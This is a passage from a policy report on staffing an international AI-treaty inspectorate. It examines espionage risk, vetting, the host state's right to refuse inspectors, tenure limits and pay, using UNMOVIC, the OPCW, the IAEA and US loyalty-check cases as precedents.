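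UNMOVIC's review recommends direct employment mainly to avoid "the perception" that borrowed staff are loyal first to their own governments. It also reports that a wide mix of nationalities made it impossible for Iraq to accuse every team of having a hidden agenda. Both benefits matter because a host that can plausibly call inspectors spies has an excuse to keep them out. But they address accusations of divided loyalty more than divided loyalty itself. Soviet staff at the UN handed their salaries to the Soviet mission even though they had UN contracts.

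Direct employment probably does most to reduce casual double reporting, because an inspector on an international salary doesn't rely on a ministry for pay and risks losing that salary by talking to one. It does much less to stop an intelligence service from placing its own officer in the inspectorate, since an officer with a second, secret employer may not depend on the inspectorate's salary. Direct hiring can even make such an officer harder to spot. Everyone knows which government lent a seconded inspector, whereas Sergey Cherkasov, a Russian who posed as a Brazilian, applied to the International Criminal Court as a private individual.

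Inspectors' next jobs also affect how independent they are of their governments. Inspectors on UNMOVIC's roster worked for the UN only when it called them up, and many of the relevant specialists had made their careers in government laboratories or armed forces. If they expected to return there, their government still had leverage over them while the UN was paying them. Longer contracts would weaken that leverage, but they would also give a spy who got through the checks more time inside the inspection body.

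Short contracts make inspectors easier to remove, whether or not the removal is justified. According to UNMOVIC's review, the chairman could decline to renew the contract of anyone who fell below the required standard. This power would also have let the chairman quietly remove a suspected spy without proof. But a powerful government could have pressed the chairman to use it against an inspector who was merely inconvenient.

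UNMOVIC inspected Iraq for only a few months before the 2003 invasion, so it is hard to tell how well its arrangements worked against spying. The case for direct employment rests mostly on the judgement of people who had worked in or with the two bodies, and on people's tendency to listen to whoever pays them.

### The removal of José Bustani

A contract with an international organisation offers limited protection, even to the organisation's head. José Bustani, a Brazilian, became the first Director-General of the OPCW in 1997. In May 2000, a year before his first term ended, the member states renewed his appointment by acclamation until May 2005. The United States came to want him removed, and the ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232* describes what followed.

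On 21 March 2002, the United States asked the OPCW's Executive Council to call on Bustani to resign. Seventeen members voted in favour, five voted against and 18 abstained, leaving the motion well short of the two-thirds majority it needed. The United States then called for a special session of all the member states, which voted on 22 April to end his appointment immediately. The vote was 48 to 7 with 43 abstentions, so slightly fewer than half of the states taking part voted to remove him.

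The stated reason for the decision was a "lack of confidence" in Bustani. The OPCW later said that some states already doubted his management in 2000 and renewed his term only because there was no other candidate. Bustani answered that nobody had accused him of specific acts serious enough to justify dismissal, and that the member states had given in to political pressure. The United States was a major contributor to the OPCW's budget, so other governments had reason to worry about what would happen if he stayed. It is not clear from their votes how many acted on this worry and how many were unhappy with his work.

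Bustani took the case to the tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. The OPCW argued that the tribunal had no authority, because his removal was a political decision and the Director-General was not a staff member. The tribunal found that the Director-General was an international civil servant, like the inspectors and other staff, because the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids all of them to take instructions from governments.

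The tribunal set aside Bustani's removal on 16 July 2003, according to Stanič (2004). The law journal article *Casenote* suggests that the judgment may have taken the law in a new direction on the disputed question of whether judges can review political decisions by an organisation's member states. The ruling came too late for Bustani, almost 15 months after his removal, when the OPCW had already had a new head for about a year.

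Nobody accused Bustani of working for a government, but his removal matters for staffing because the head of an inspectorate would have to refuse a powerful state's candidate or dismiss its spy. If that state can get the head removed, ordinary inspectors have reason to doubt that their contracts will protect them when they resist it. An AI inspectorate that relied on the United States and China for most of its money would be at least as exposed to this pressure as the OPCW was. Secondment would not solve the problem, because a government could recall an official it had lent.

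### Inspectors who openly work for the other side

Party-on-party inspection avoids divided loyalty by giving up on neutral inspectors. At Votkinsk and in Utah, the host could treat every inspector as a possible intelligence officer without accusing anyone of breaking an oath.

The INF Treaty's rules made this easier by limiting what the inspectors at the gate could reach. They could weigh any departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, and in some cases X-ray it. But they could not enter the factory, as Scher and colleagues note. A spy posing as an inspector would therefore have seen roughly the same vehicles as an honest inspector. Each side also had people at the other's plant, so a government that expelled inspectors on a pretext risked losing its own access.

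In this arrangement, an inspecting government has to fear an insider who works for the host. If Moscow had paid an American inspector at Votkinsk to overlook a missile, Washington would have been the victim, but it could at least have used its own security services to vet and investigate the inspector. An international body has to ask governments for that kind of help, and some of those governments may be running the spies.

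AI inspectors could not do their whole job from outside a site, because a model can leave a data centre through a cable, while a missile needs a large vehicle. Scher and colleagues think that measuring power, heat and network traffic from outside would give some clues about what the chips are doing, but that reasonable assurance would probably also require measures such as cameras, mechanisms on the chips and inspectors inside. Party-on-party inspection therefore suits some jobs better than others. An American company might tolerate a Chinese official who counts server racks, but it would have much more to fear from one who reads its training code, since everybody would expect that official to report the contents to Beijing.

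The number of inspections also grows quickly as more states join. Two states need two sets, one in each direction, but ten states would need 90.

### A draft treaty with national and international inspectors

Scher and colleagues combine national and international inspection in their November 2025 draft treaty on superintelligence. The draft would set up an international Coalition Technical Body, with its own Director-General and divisions for tasks such as tracking chips and restricting research. The United States and China would also each run a separate verification effort, built on their existing intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues believe both countries would insist on reaching their own conclusions, and that the duplication would make everyone more confident the treaty was working.

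National officials would do much of the most sensitive work. American and Chinese officials would approve training runs and interview AI researchers. The international body would coordinate the interviews, and the researcher's own government could sit in. The two countries would also provide auditors to work permanently inside high-risk organisations, such as companies that used to do AI research. For challenge inspections, both the inspected state and the state requesting the inspection would have to approve the team's members.

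Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the international body would have to give the American and Chinese governments, unfiltered, everything it received or produced that was relevant to compliance. The draft therefore legalises, for these two governments, most of what would elsewhere be double reporting. The article that sets up the body does not specify whether its staff would be employees or people on loan. It also lacks the ban on staff taking instructions from governments that appears in the UN Charter and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The draft leaves many details to later annexes, which could include staffing rules.

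One advantage of this openness is that Washington and Beijing would each know that the other sees the same files. But each country would keep its own analysis private, and the other would want to know what it had noticed. Some of the spying would probably move from the international staff to the two national teams. Both governments would still want training methods and other secrets that never appeared in a compliance report.

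The sharing rule could also endanger whistleblowers. Another clause requires the body to protect their identities and disclose them only when strictly necessary, but the draft does not settle which clause takes priority. If a Chinese engineer told the body about a hidden training run, the engineer's name might count as information relevant to compliance, which the body must pass to Beijing. Even if the body withheld the name, the unfiltered report might contain enough detail to identify the engineer. An American engineer would face the same problem with Washington. Unless the drafters fix this, engineers may not report anything.

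The Director-General would depend heavily on the two governments. Their council would appoint the Director-General for four years and could renew the appointment once or recall them at any time. Council members would also provide the whole regular budget. If the council's consensus rule covers a recall, neither country alone could remove a Director-General, which would be better protection than Bustani had. But either could block a second term and veto the body's decisions in the meantime.

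### What other states would lose

The draft would treat the other member states differently from the two powers. An Indian company that wanted to start one of the larger permitted training runs would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at its data centre. India would have no matching right to approve a run in Texas or Shanghai. Both inspectors could lawfully report to their own governments, so the company would be exposing its methods to two foreign states.

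Every member state would also have to register its monitored chip clusters, including their locations and, where available, the chips' serial numbers. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days. The international body would pass this information to the United States and China. Other members would have no comparable right to unfiltered information. They could ask for a challenge inspection, but it would go ahead only if the council agreed by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The council could amend the treaty without the other members' consent. It could invite selected states to its discussions or admit new members, but would not have to.

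In return, smaller states would pay nothing towards the regular budget and could keep using AI chips under supervision. They might also learn more about the two leading powers than they could on their own, since Washington and Beijing would each have a strong reason to expose the other's cheating. This last benefit disappears when both want to hide the same kind of thing. The draft allows foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive facilities. Both countries might be happy to interpret this restriction broadly for their military data centres, and a third state would have no inspector of its own to object.

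Neutral staff would therefore matter more to the other states than to the two powers, which could fall back on their own intelligence agencies. The automatic inspections that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose might protect the other states' interests, because no government would have to make an accusation. They observe that states have tended not to request challenge inspections when the suspected violator had a great power as its patron. Automatic triggers would help only if the people who set them and read the data did not work for the powers under suspicion.

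Baker and colleagues mention a compromise in which a national verification office would hire citizens of third countries to conduct interviews. An engineer might speak more freely to such an interviewer than to an official from a rival power. But the interviewers would still work for a national government, which would have the same control over their pay and dismissal as it has over employees who are its own citizens.

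Belfield expects fear of Chinese espionage to be one reason an international AI agency might consist only of the United States and its allies. Such an agency would have no openly Chinese staff, though Chinese intelligence could still recruit its employees. It would also have no right to inspect data centres in China, the access Washington would most want from an agreement.

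## Who may vet or refuse an inspector, and what can vetting detect?

A state that opens its data centres to inspectors will want a say in who comes, whoever employs them. Nuclear and chemical weapons treaties provide this through designation, a procedure under which the host state accepts or refuses each inspector by name. The host can check each name against its own intelligence files and refuse anyone it suspects, but it can also refuse inspectors because they are good at finding violations.

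### How a state accepts or refuses an IAEA inspector

The IAEA's agreements with most states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons follow a model text, INFCIRC/153, which the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reproduces. Under this text, the Director General sends the state, in writing, the name, nationality, grade and qualifications of each official proposed as an inspector. The state has 30 days to reply. If it accepts, the Director General may designate that person as an inspector for the state, which must then issue any necessary visa as quickly as possible.

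The state can object to an inspector at this stage or later, and the model text does not require it to give a reason. The agency then has to propose somebody else. If a state's repeated refusals impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the Board of Governors, the member states that oversee the agency, "with a view to appropriate action", which the model text does not define. Older IAEA rules for inspectors had the same 30-day deadline for a reply and much the same referral to the Board.

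A state can also keep an inspector out by never replying, since the Director General may designate only people the state has accepted. The IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) warns that both slow replies and refusals can disrupt inspections. Under the Additional Protocol, a later agreement that gives inspectors wider access, silence counts as acceptance three months after the agency notifies the state that the Board has approved an official as an inspector. The protocol also requires visas that allow repeated entry and last at least a year, because applying for a new visa before each trip would alert the state to a surprise visit.

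Designation gives the host's intelligence service a list of people who may visit, often months in advance. The agency usually announces a routine inspection between a day and a week ahead, and must then name the inspectors who are coming. A service could use the time before a visit to look into their debts, families and past jobs, to spot a rival's agent or find someone worth recruiting.

The right to refuse an inspector protects the host but does not protect the inspectorate from the host. If the host's own intelligence service has recruited an inspector, the host will accept that person. It could also keep refusing other candidates until the inspectorate proposed the recruited one.

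### How the chemical weapons treaty limits refusals

The designation rules in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* are similar, but they make it harder for a state to obstruct an inspection at the last minute.

| | IAEA | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| The state does not reply | No designation under the model agreement; acceptance after three months under the Additional Protocol | Acceptance after 30 days |
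| Reason for refusing | Not required | Optional |
| The state objects to someone it has already accepted | The Director General withdraws the designation | The objection takes effect after 30 days |
| The state objects after learning of an inspection | No special rule | The inspector stays on the team for that inspection |
| The state refuses too many people | Referral to the Board of Governors | Referral to the Executive Council |

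The rule on objections after notice matters most for a surprise inspection. Without it, a host that learned who was coming could reject the one inspector likely to understand what it was hiding. An AI inspectorate would be especially vulnerable because a team might include only one assessor who could judge a particular kind of training code.

The rule can also harm an honest host. Suppose a state discovers that an inspector works for a rival service, and the next morning it receives notice of an inspection that names that inspector. The state must let the person in. It can send escorts and complain to the Director-General, but it cannot remove the inspector from that team. This is probably acceptable at a chemical plant, where the inspector mostly sees tanks and pipes. It would be much harder to accept for a company whose training methods a spy could memorise in an afternoon.

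When one state owns a site on another's territory, the convention also requires both states to accept the inspectors. If an AI treaty copied this rule for foreign-owned data centres, either government could refuse an inspector.

### How American law protects inspected sites

The United States added its own restrictions in a 2006 law, found in the U.S. Code under *IAEA inspections and visits*. Nationals of states that the Secretary of State has listed as supporters of international terrorism may not enter the country to carry out inspections under the Additional Protocol or a related agreement. US government personnel must accompany IAEA inspectors at all times. At least every five years, the President must assess the sites open to inspection for vulnerabilities and foreign intelligence risks.

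Before the government declares a site to the IAEA, every agency with a national security interest in the site must examine it. The President then certifies to Congress that measures are in place to protect information of direct national security significance.

The nationality rule is a poor defence against spying. A government can run capable spies without supporting terrorism, and most nationals of a listed country are not spies. The escorts and site assessments are more useful because they don't depend on knowing which inspectors are spies. An escort who keeps inspectors on the agreed route restricts all of them equally, including any undetected spy.

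Five years between assessments would be too long for an AI data centre, because in that time its owner might replace most of the chips and change what it uses them for.

The U.S. Code requires an FBI agent to accompany each inspection it covers under the chemical weapons treaty, except at plants that destroy chemical weapons. It bars employees of the federal environmental and workplace safety regulators from attending. Congress presumably wanted to reassure companies that an arms inspection would not turn into a search for unrelated offences. AI companies might similarly worry about escorts from their own government, who would see whatever the inspectors saw.

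Under *22 U.S.C. § 6723*, the U.S. President can object to an inspector whose participation would pose a risk to national security or to the country's "economic well-being", and no court can review the decision. For AI, the economic ground could cover almost every capable inspector, because anyone who understands training code well enough to check it also knows enough to help a competitor.

### Iran's removal of experienced inspectors

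A state can damage inspections by using its right to refuse inspectors. In September 2023, Iran withdrew the designations of several IAEA inspectors, shortly after withdrawing another's. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi (2023), said in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran* that they had unique knowledge of uranium enrichment and had done essential work at Iran's enrichment plants. He said the decision had removed about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for Iran. He condemned it as disproportionate but conceded that Iran's safeguards agreement "formally permitted" it.

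Iran seems to have chosen these inspectors by nationality. Dawn's *IAEA condemns Iran's barring of inspectors* (2023) cites a Vienna-based diplomat who said Iran had removed all the French and German members of the inspection team, which already had no American or British members. Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023) reports that Iran's foreign ministry called the move retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain.

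Although Iran has accused IAEA inspectors of spying, it said it removed these inspectors because of a dispute with their governments. The removals may still have slightly reduced the risk of spying, if a French or German service had an agent on the team. But a service that wanted someone in Iran's enrichment plants could have used a person with a different passport. The harm to the inspections was much more certain, because the agency could not quickly replace people who had spent years learning about those plants.

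The agency had no effective remedy. In November, Grossi told the Board of Governors that Iran's actions conflicted with the cooperation its agreement required, but the Board took no action against Iran at that meeting, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate*. VOA's *Iran's Barring of Inspectors Is Serious Blow to IAEA's Work, Grossi Says* reports that he called the loss of the inspectors a "very serious blow" to the agency's work.

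The chemical weapons treaty's rules would have kept the inspectors in place for another 30 days and prevented Iran from removing them from any inspection it already knew about. After that, the dispute would have gone to a council of member states much like the IAEA's Board.

An AI treaty could limit refusals more strictly, for example by letting each state refuse a fixed number of people a year without explanation. To refuse more, a state would have to show its evidence in confidence to a small panel. Governments might dislike this because the evidence could expose an informant. The United States and China are unlikely to join a treaty that gives them no right to refuse inspectors, so limiting that right is probably the most that drafters could get.

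### What the IAEA and OPCW disclose about their own checks

A host sees each candidate only after the inspectorate has hired them. The inspectorate's own checks therefore matter more for its headquarters, where a spy who never visits a site could still read reports and inspection plans.

The published rules disclose little about background checks on inspectors. The Additional Protocol requires the IAEA to have a "stringent regime" for protecting confidential information, including suitable conditions of employment and procedures for breaches. The IAEA guidance describes a comprehensive system of classification and access controls, and refers readers to a briefing on information security that only member states can obtain. Its sections on protecting information and designating inspectors do not mention background checks.

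The OPCW must tell states each inspector's name, nationality, rank, qualifications and professional experience. The designation rules in the Chemical Weapons Convention do not require the OPCW to investigate a candidate's finances, relatives or links to an intelligence service, or to assure the host state that anyone else has done so.

Either organisation may check more than these rules require. Keeping the methods secret would make sense, since an intelligence service that knew exactly what an inspectorate looked for could prepare its officer to pass. But secrecy also means that a host state cannot tell a careful check from a cursory one, so it will rely on its own files.

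An inspectorate can do some useful vetting without any government's help. It can ask a university to confirm a degree, call former colleagues, and look for gaps or contradictions in a CV. A fabricated career is hard to support in detail if the inspectorate contacts people the candidate did not suggest. But the inspectorate has no police records, tax records or reports from informants. In some countries, as once in the Soviet Union, it may also be unable to get a truthful answer about a candidate's past jobs.

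### When the candidate's own government does the vetting

The candidate's own government usually has the best information about them. It may know about a criminal record, a dismissal for leaking documents or a suspicious payment from abroad. But if that government is placing the candidate as a spy, it will report that they are clean.

Even an honest government can use vetting to control who is hired, as the United States did with its own citizens. In January 1953, President Truman issued Executive Order 10422, which required an investigation of every American the UN employed or was considering employing. Other organisations could join the arrangement by agreement, and the World Health Organization did.

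Officials first searched the files of the FBI, military intelligence and other agencies, though for some short-term jobs they searched only the State Department's. If they found anything "derogatory", the FBI carried out a full field investigation, according to the order's text as published by the Office of the Federal Register. A Loyalty Board then considered the case, offered the person a hearing and gave an advisory opinion, which the Secretary of State passed to the organisation's head.

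The Loyalty Board had to decide whether there was reasonable doubt about a person's loyalty "to the Government of the United States". Some of its grounds for doubt, such as espionage, would matter to any inspectorate. But UN staff are supposed to answer only to the UN, and an American who secretly reported to the CIA would easily have passed a test of loyalty to Washington. By the 1980s, the order also let officials on loan from a US agency skip a new file search if an earlier search had been favourable and no derogatory information had emerged since. These officials were among the people most likely to keep reporting to Washington.

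The grounds also included political opinions. The FBI investigated David Ozonoff, a doctor, in 1970 before WHO hired him for six months to write a monograph. WHO was interested in hiring him again but would not process his application until he submitted to another loyalty check. He sued instead. In *David Ozonoff v. William P. Berzak*, Judge Stephen Breyer (1984) ruled for a federal appeals court that the order requiring these checks violated the constitutional right to free speech as it applied to WHO applicants. The order counted "advocacy of revolution" against them, which could deter people from expressing lawful opinions. The government argued that its findings were only advisory. Breyer replied that a finding of doubtful loyalty would very probably prevent an applicant from getting the job, and that he saw nothing in the record to suggest that international organisations routinely ignored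 such findings.

A government could also block an appointment without accusing anyone. William Hinton, a Pennsylvania farmer who wrote books about China, worked as a consultant on a grassland project in Inner Mongolia for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). The US government cleared him in 1980, 1981 and 1982. In 1983 he applied again and got no answer. The FAO told him it could not complete his appointment without the clearance report, and he lost the job. He returned to the project that year as an employee of the Chinese government.

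Hinton sued in early 1984 and received his clearance on 5 April, eight days after a conference with the judge. Judge Troutman (1986) wrote in *Hinton v. Devine* that the delay had lasted about 20 months. The government never explained it. Hinton believed his political writing was the cause. Government lawyers called him an "author of political propaganda", which made his suspicion more plausible but did not prove it.

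Troutman found the whole order unconstitutional. He objected that officials could pass unchecked derogatory information to an international organisation before the person concerned could answer it, and that nobody had defined "derogatory". The court also barred the US government from advising any international organisation about the loyalty of Hinton or any other American citizen, as Roy recounts in *U.S. Loyalty Program for Certain UN Employees Declared Unconstitutional*. Taken literally, the injunction would have stopped the government from warning an organisation even about an American who really was a spy.

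Both rulings relied on rights in the US Constitution. A Chinese or Russian candidate who lost a job this way would probably have no comparable court to turn to, so an AI inspectorate would have to put the protections into its own rules.

As a safeguard, the inspectorate could copy the treaties' rule on silence and go ahead without a government's reply if none came within, say, 60 days. This would have prevented the delay that led to Hinton losing his job. The inspectorate could also ask a narrower question than the Loyalty Board did, namely whether a candidate has hidden ties to any government, including the one answering. It does not need to know the candidate's views on revolution. The candidate should be able to respond to whatever the government sends.

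The inspectorate could also ask other governments about a candidate. Information from the FBI helped to expose Sergey Cherkasov, a Russian posing as a Brazilian, whom neither Russia nor Brazil was likely to have reported. But other governments have reasons to lie. One could invent a suspicion about a talented candidate from a rival country, and the inspectorate would struggle to disprove it if that government refused to reveal its source. It would be safer to treat such a warning as a reason to investigate than as proof.

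### How many spies would a check catch?

Suppose an inspectorate had a check that caught 80% of spies and wrongly flagged 10% of everyone else. These and the other numbers in this example are invented, because nobody knows the true ones. The table compares an open competition, where one candidate in 100 is a spy, with a government's list of nominees, where one in four is a spy the government put there. American agencies estimated that about a quarter of Soviet staff in the UN Secretariat were spies.

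| Invented example | Open competition | One government's nominees |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 500 | 40 |
| Spies among them | 5 | 10 |
| Spies the check flags | 4 | 8 |
| Honest people it flags | About 50 | 3 |
| People it clears | About 446, including 1 spy | 29, including 2 spies |
| Chance that a flagged person is a spy | About 7% | About 73% |
| Chance that a cleared person is a spy | About 0.2% | About 7% |

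In the open competition, the check finds four of the five spies, but more than nine out of ten people it flags are honest. It wrongly flags 10% of the 495 honest candidates, so if the inspectorate rejected everyone flagged, it would lose about 50 honest candidates to keep out four spies. It might accept that loss for a job that thousands of people could do, but not for one that needs a rare expert.

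A flag is strong evidence that a government nominee is a spy, but clearance means much less for nominees than for candidates in the open competition. A nominee who passes the check is almost as likely to be a spy as an open-competition candidate who fails it, at about 7% each. To make cleared nominees as safe as cleared open-competition candidates, the check would have to catch more than 99% of spies at the same false-alarm rate.

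Where candidates come from can therefore matter more than how well they are checked. If some governments are trying to place spies, an inspectorate that accepts short lists from them starts with a worse pool than one that advertises its posts. It won't know which governments are doing this, or how many spies they have nominated. Publicly treating one country's candidates as more suspicious would insult the honest majority of them and probably their government.

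A second check could reduce the false alarms. Suppose investigators rechecked everyone flagged in the open competition, with the same error rates. They would flag about three spies and five honest people again, few enough to examine each case closely. But they would also wrongly clear about one of the four spies the first check caught.

This calculation assumes that the two checks fail independently, but real checks often miss the same people. If both rely on documents, a forged birth certificate that fools the first investigator will probably fool the second. Professional officers also prepare for the questions they expect, so a check that catches 80% of spies might catch mainly careless amateurs and miss most trained officers. An inspectorate would do better to combine different kinds of evidence, such as a document search and conversations with people who knew the candidate as a student.

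The same arithmetic applies to polygraphs and any other method of finding a few spies among many honest people. A seller's claim that a test "catches 80% of spies" is of little use to the inspectorate unless it also knows how many honest people the test flags and how many spies are likely to apply.

### Checks after an inspector is hired

The inspectorate would have to repeat its checks to catch inspectors who turn disloyal after joining. If an inspector ran up gambling debts in their third year and accepted money from an intelligence service in their fourth, a repeat check could find the debts before the service approached them, or unexplained money afterwards.

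The interval between checks determines how long a newly recruited spy can work before facing one. If checks happen every five years, someone recruited the day after a check has almost five years until the next. Annual checks would shorten this to a year but produce more false alarms. If each check wrongly flagged 10% of honest staff at random, an honest inspector would have about a 41% chance of being flagged at least once in five annual checks (1 − 0.9⁵). The inspectorate would therefore need a quiet and fair way to clear people, or its staff would dread the checks and some of the best would leave.

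Frequent checks make the most sense for the few people whose disloyalty would do the most damage. These include the assessors who read training code, the planners who choose which sites to visit, and the personnel officers who know everyone's weaknesses. A technician who counts chips under escort could go longer between checks.

Each time a national government vetted an inspector again, it would have a new chance to interfere. Hinton's three earlier clearances did not protect him in the fourth year. Inspectors whose contracts depended on a new report from their home government every year might hesitate to write a finding that embarrassed the people who prepared the report. The inspectorate should therefore run the routine checks itself and ask governments only whether they have new and specific information.

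The inspectorate would also have to guard what it learned from vetting. A vetting file would help a hostile service even more than the ordinary personnel files that Soviet staff exploited at the UN, because it would record debts, affairs and family troubles that an investigator had already confirmed. If the inspectorate kept only the outcome of each check and destroyed the details once the case was closed, a spy in the personnel office would have less to steal, but later investigators would find it harder to notice a pattern that developed over several years.

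Most of these checks would miss double reporting, because it can happen without debts, false documents or secret income. A vetting officer could ask about it directly, but would find out only if the person admitted it.

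## How much competence does neutrality cost?

An inspectorate can only vet the people who apply, and few of the people who could judge a frontier training run are neutral. Most learned the work at a handful of AI companies, most of which are in the two countries that an agreement would have to cover. An inspectorate that turned them all away might win more trust from governments, but companies could deceive it more easily.

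### Where the experts are

At a major AI conference in 2026, mainland China and Hong Kong together accounted for more than half of the papers and the United States for about 32%, according to The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026). That leaves less than a fifth for the rest of the world. Tsinghua University in Beijing alone had 332 accepted papers.

Many AI researchers in the United States studied in China. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, a 2023 survey by the think tank MacroPolo, found that 75% of top researchers at American institutions took their first degree in the United States or China, up from 58% in 2019. Researchers of Chinese origin who already work in the United States have mostly stayed, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), but more of China's talented researchers now seem to remain in China from the start.

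These mixed careers make it hard to say who is neutral. Washington might distrust a researcher who has relatives in China, and Beijing might distrust the same person for working ten years at an American company. Neither suspicion is evidence against the researcher, but either government could use it as a reason to reject them.

Conference papers probably understate how concentrated the relevant knowledge is. A professor in Nairobi or São Paulo who reads every paper may still fail to recognise a training method that one company has kept secret. The UN weapons inspectorate UNMOVIC similarly found that few people had hands-on experience of mass-producing chemical and biological weapons agents, and that those who did came from very few states. Most had learned their trade in a government weapons programme, whereas an AI assessor would have learned it at a company that the inspectorate might have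 to inspect.

### What UNMOVIC lost by starting afresh

UNMOVIC is the closest thing to a test of what happens when an inspectorate gives up experience for independence. When inspections resumed, 75% of its inspectors had never been to Iraq, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Inexperience marks team of inspectors*. Tim McCarthy, who had taken part in 15 UNSCOM inspections, told the newspaper that he needed five or six visits before he began to grasp the scope of Iraq's weapons programmes. UNMOVIC had 60 days to file its first report. Its own review describes a "tug of war" over its experienced staff, because it needed them both to lead inspections and to write reports in New York.

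Some of this inexperience may have been deliberate. Soon after the Security Council created UNMOVIC, the Washington Institute reported that some Council members wanted to keep experienced arms control professionals off the staff to placate Iraq, and that Hans Blix was resisting. He seems to have partly succeeded, since some of UNSCOM's experienced people stayed on.

Critics also objected to UNMOVIC's rule that no information from inspections could go back to national agencies. The Wisconsin Project's *Why Iraq Will Defeat Arms Inspectors* argued that this removed the agencies' main incentive to offer useful tips. The Congressional Research Service (March 2003) likewise warned that the new rules on sharing intelligence and hiring inspectors might hinder UNMOVIC's work. An AI inspectorate that needed national agencies' help to find hidden data centres would face the same trade-off between withholding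 information from them and getting their tips.

After the American-led search team found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, its first leader, David Kay, told Congress that "we were almost all wrong". *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors*, published by the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, recounts this and adds that Washington and London had ignored plenty of information from the UN inspectors. UNMOVIC's inexperienced staff were therefore closer to the truth than the intelligence agencies. But this doesn't prove that they were good at finding weapons, because inspectors who overlooked hidden weapons would also have reported finding none. UNMOVIC's greater independence also failed to persuade the governments preparing to invade.

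A mix of nationalities can also improve an inspectorate's judgement. Jonathan Tucker, who served with the UN in Iraq in 1995, told The Christian Science Monitor that French and Russian inspectors tended to give the Iraqis the benefit of the doubt, while Americans and Britons were much more sceptical. The sceptics were right in 1995, when Iraq was still hiding a biological weapons programme, but by 2003 the more trusting view was closer to the truth. UNMOVIC's review concludes that staff from countries without weapons expertise brought viewpoints that could "temper or alter judgments". If an AI inspectorate hired only former employees of American AI companies, its staff would probably share blind spots, however skilled they were.

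### The OPCW's seven-year limit

The OPCW limits most of its professional staff to seven years' service. Its member states call it a "non-career organisation", meaning people work there for a time and then return to other jobs. Regular turnover frees posts for newer experts and for nationals of underrepresented countries. The decisions that loosened the limit do not mention spying, so any protection the limit gives against it may be a side effect.

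The limit has caused a considerable loss of expertise. OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2022) explains that the pandemic had reduced inspections between 2020 and 2022, so newer inspectors had not gained enough experience for promotion. Meanwhile, 21 inspection team leaders were due to reach the limit in 2023. If the OPCW has about 100 inspectors, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate, it was about to lose a fifth of them in one year.

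The member states responded by renewing a permission, first given in 2014, to rehire former inspectors. A year later, a decision allowed the Director-General to keep some serving staff beyond seven years (OPCW, 2023). The Executive Council then went further and let some former staff return for a full second term (OPCW, 2025).

| | 2022 decision | 2023 decision | 2025 decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stay or return | Former inspectors | Serving staff who reach the limit | Former staff, in posts that the Director-General selects |
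| Extra service | Up to three years, once | One year at a time, up to three years | Another seven years, once |
| Break beforehand | Required, with no minimum length | None | Normally at least three years, but the Director-General can waive it |
| Main condition | No other qualified candidate is available | Continuity requires it and the person's record is excellent | The person competes with other candidates |
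| Maximum number | 20% of inspectors | 10 posts at a time | 20 posts at a time |
| Review | 2024 | After three years | 2027 |

Someone who returned under the 2025 decision could serve 14 years in all. The text does not seem to rule out 17 years for someone who had received a three-year extension before first leaving.

Limiting how long inspectors can serve gives an intelligence service less time to recruit an inspector or make use of one it has recruited. If services recruited 1% of honest inspectors each year (an invented rate) and nobody caught the recruits, about 3% of the staff would be working for a service at any time under a seven-year limit, compared with about 9% if everyone stayed for 20 years. The limit also makes a long preparation like Sergey Cherkasov's less worthwhile, since a service might hesitate to spend twelve years preparing someone for a post they would lose after seven.

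A tenure limit does less against spies whom a service places from the start. If one new employee in 50 is a spy, then spies will hold roughly one post in 50 whether people stay for seven years or 20. With a staff of 100, a seven-year limit means hiring about 14 people a year instead of five, and the inspectorate has to vet every one of them. But a placed spy would have less time to rise to a senior post.

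The limit also means that every inspector must eventually find another job, which may give governments the same leverage they had over specialists on UNMOVIC's roster who expected to return to government laboratories. An American AI inspector would be more likely to leave for a private company than for a ministry. Washington might have less influence over that job, but the company might be one the inspector had visited. In China, where the state has more influence over private companies, an inspector could depend on both the government and a company they had visited for their next job.

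The 2025 exception could help a spy more than the other two. A former inspector might work for their home government for three years, agree to spy for its intelligence service, and return to the OPCW for seven years with old friends and a good reputation. An AI inspectorate that rehired people should vet them as thoroughly as new applicants. But it would probably still need some exception, because it would start with even fewer experienced inspectors than the OPCW had.

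### What low pay does

Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior machine learning engineers who work on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million, or between four and 37 times as much, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. Promotion would not close the gap, since the 2026 job advertisement *Director, Verification (D-2) (Re-opened)* estimates total pay of $15,952 a month, or about $191,000 a year, for the head of the OPCW's whole verification division. The OPCW reopened the advertisement to get more candidates, though pay may not have been the reason it needed them.

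Some good engineers would still take the job at low pay because they believed in it or wanted to leave industry. Others could afford to take it because they owned shares in a former employer, which would give them a financial interest in what the inspectors found. Low pay drives away many honest candidates, but it would not deter an officer placed by an intelligence service, because the service could add to the salary.

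Lower pay may also make honest inspectors easier for intelligence services to recruit. A secret payment of $200,000 a year would triple the income of an inspector earning $100,000, but add only a fifth to the income of an engineer earning $1 million. Money is not the only motive, since people also spy out of conviction, resentment or fear.

Instead of paying a bribe, a government could also have a friendly company let the inspector know that a job worth $1 million a year would be waiting. Investigators would struggle to prove that the offer was a reward, because the company might have wanted to hire the same person anyway. Chinese companies already compete hard for AI researchers. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* describes Ant Group, Taobao and others looking for returning researchers at an AI conference.

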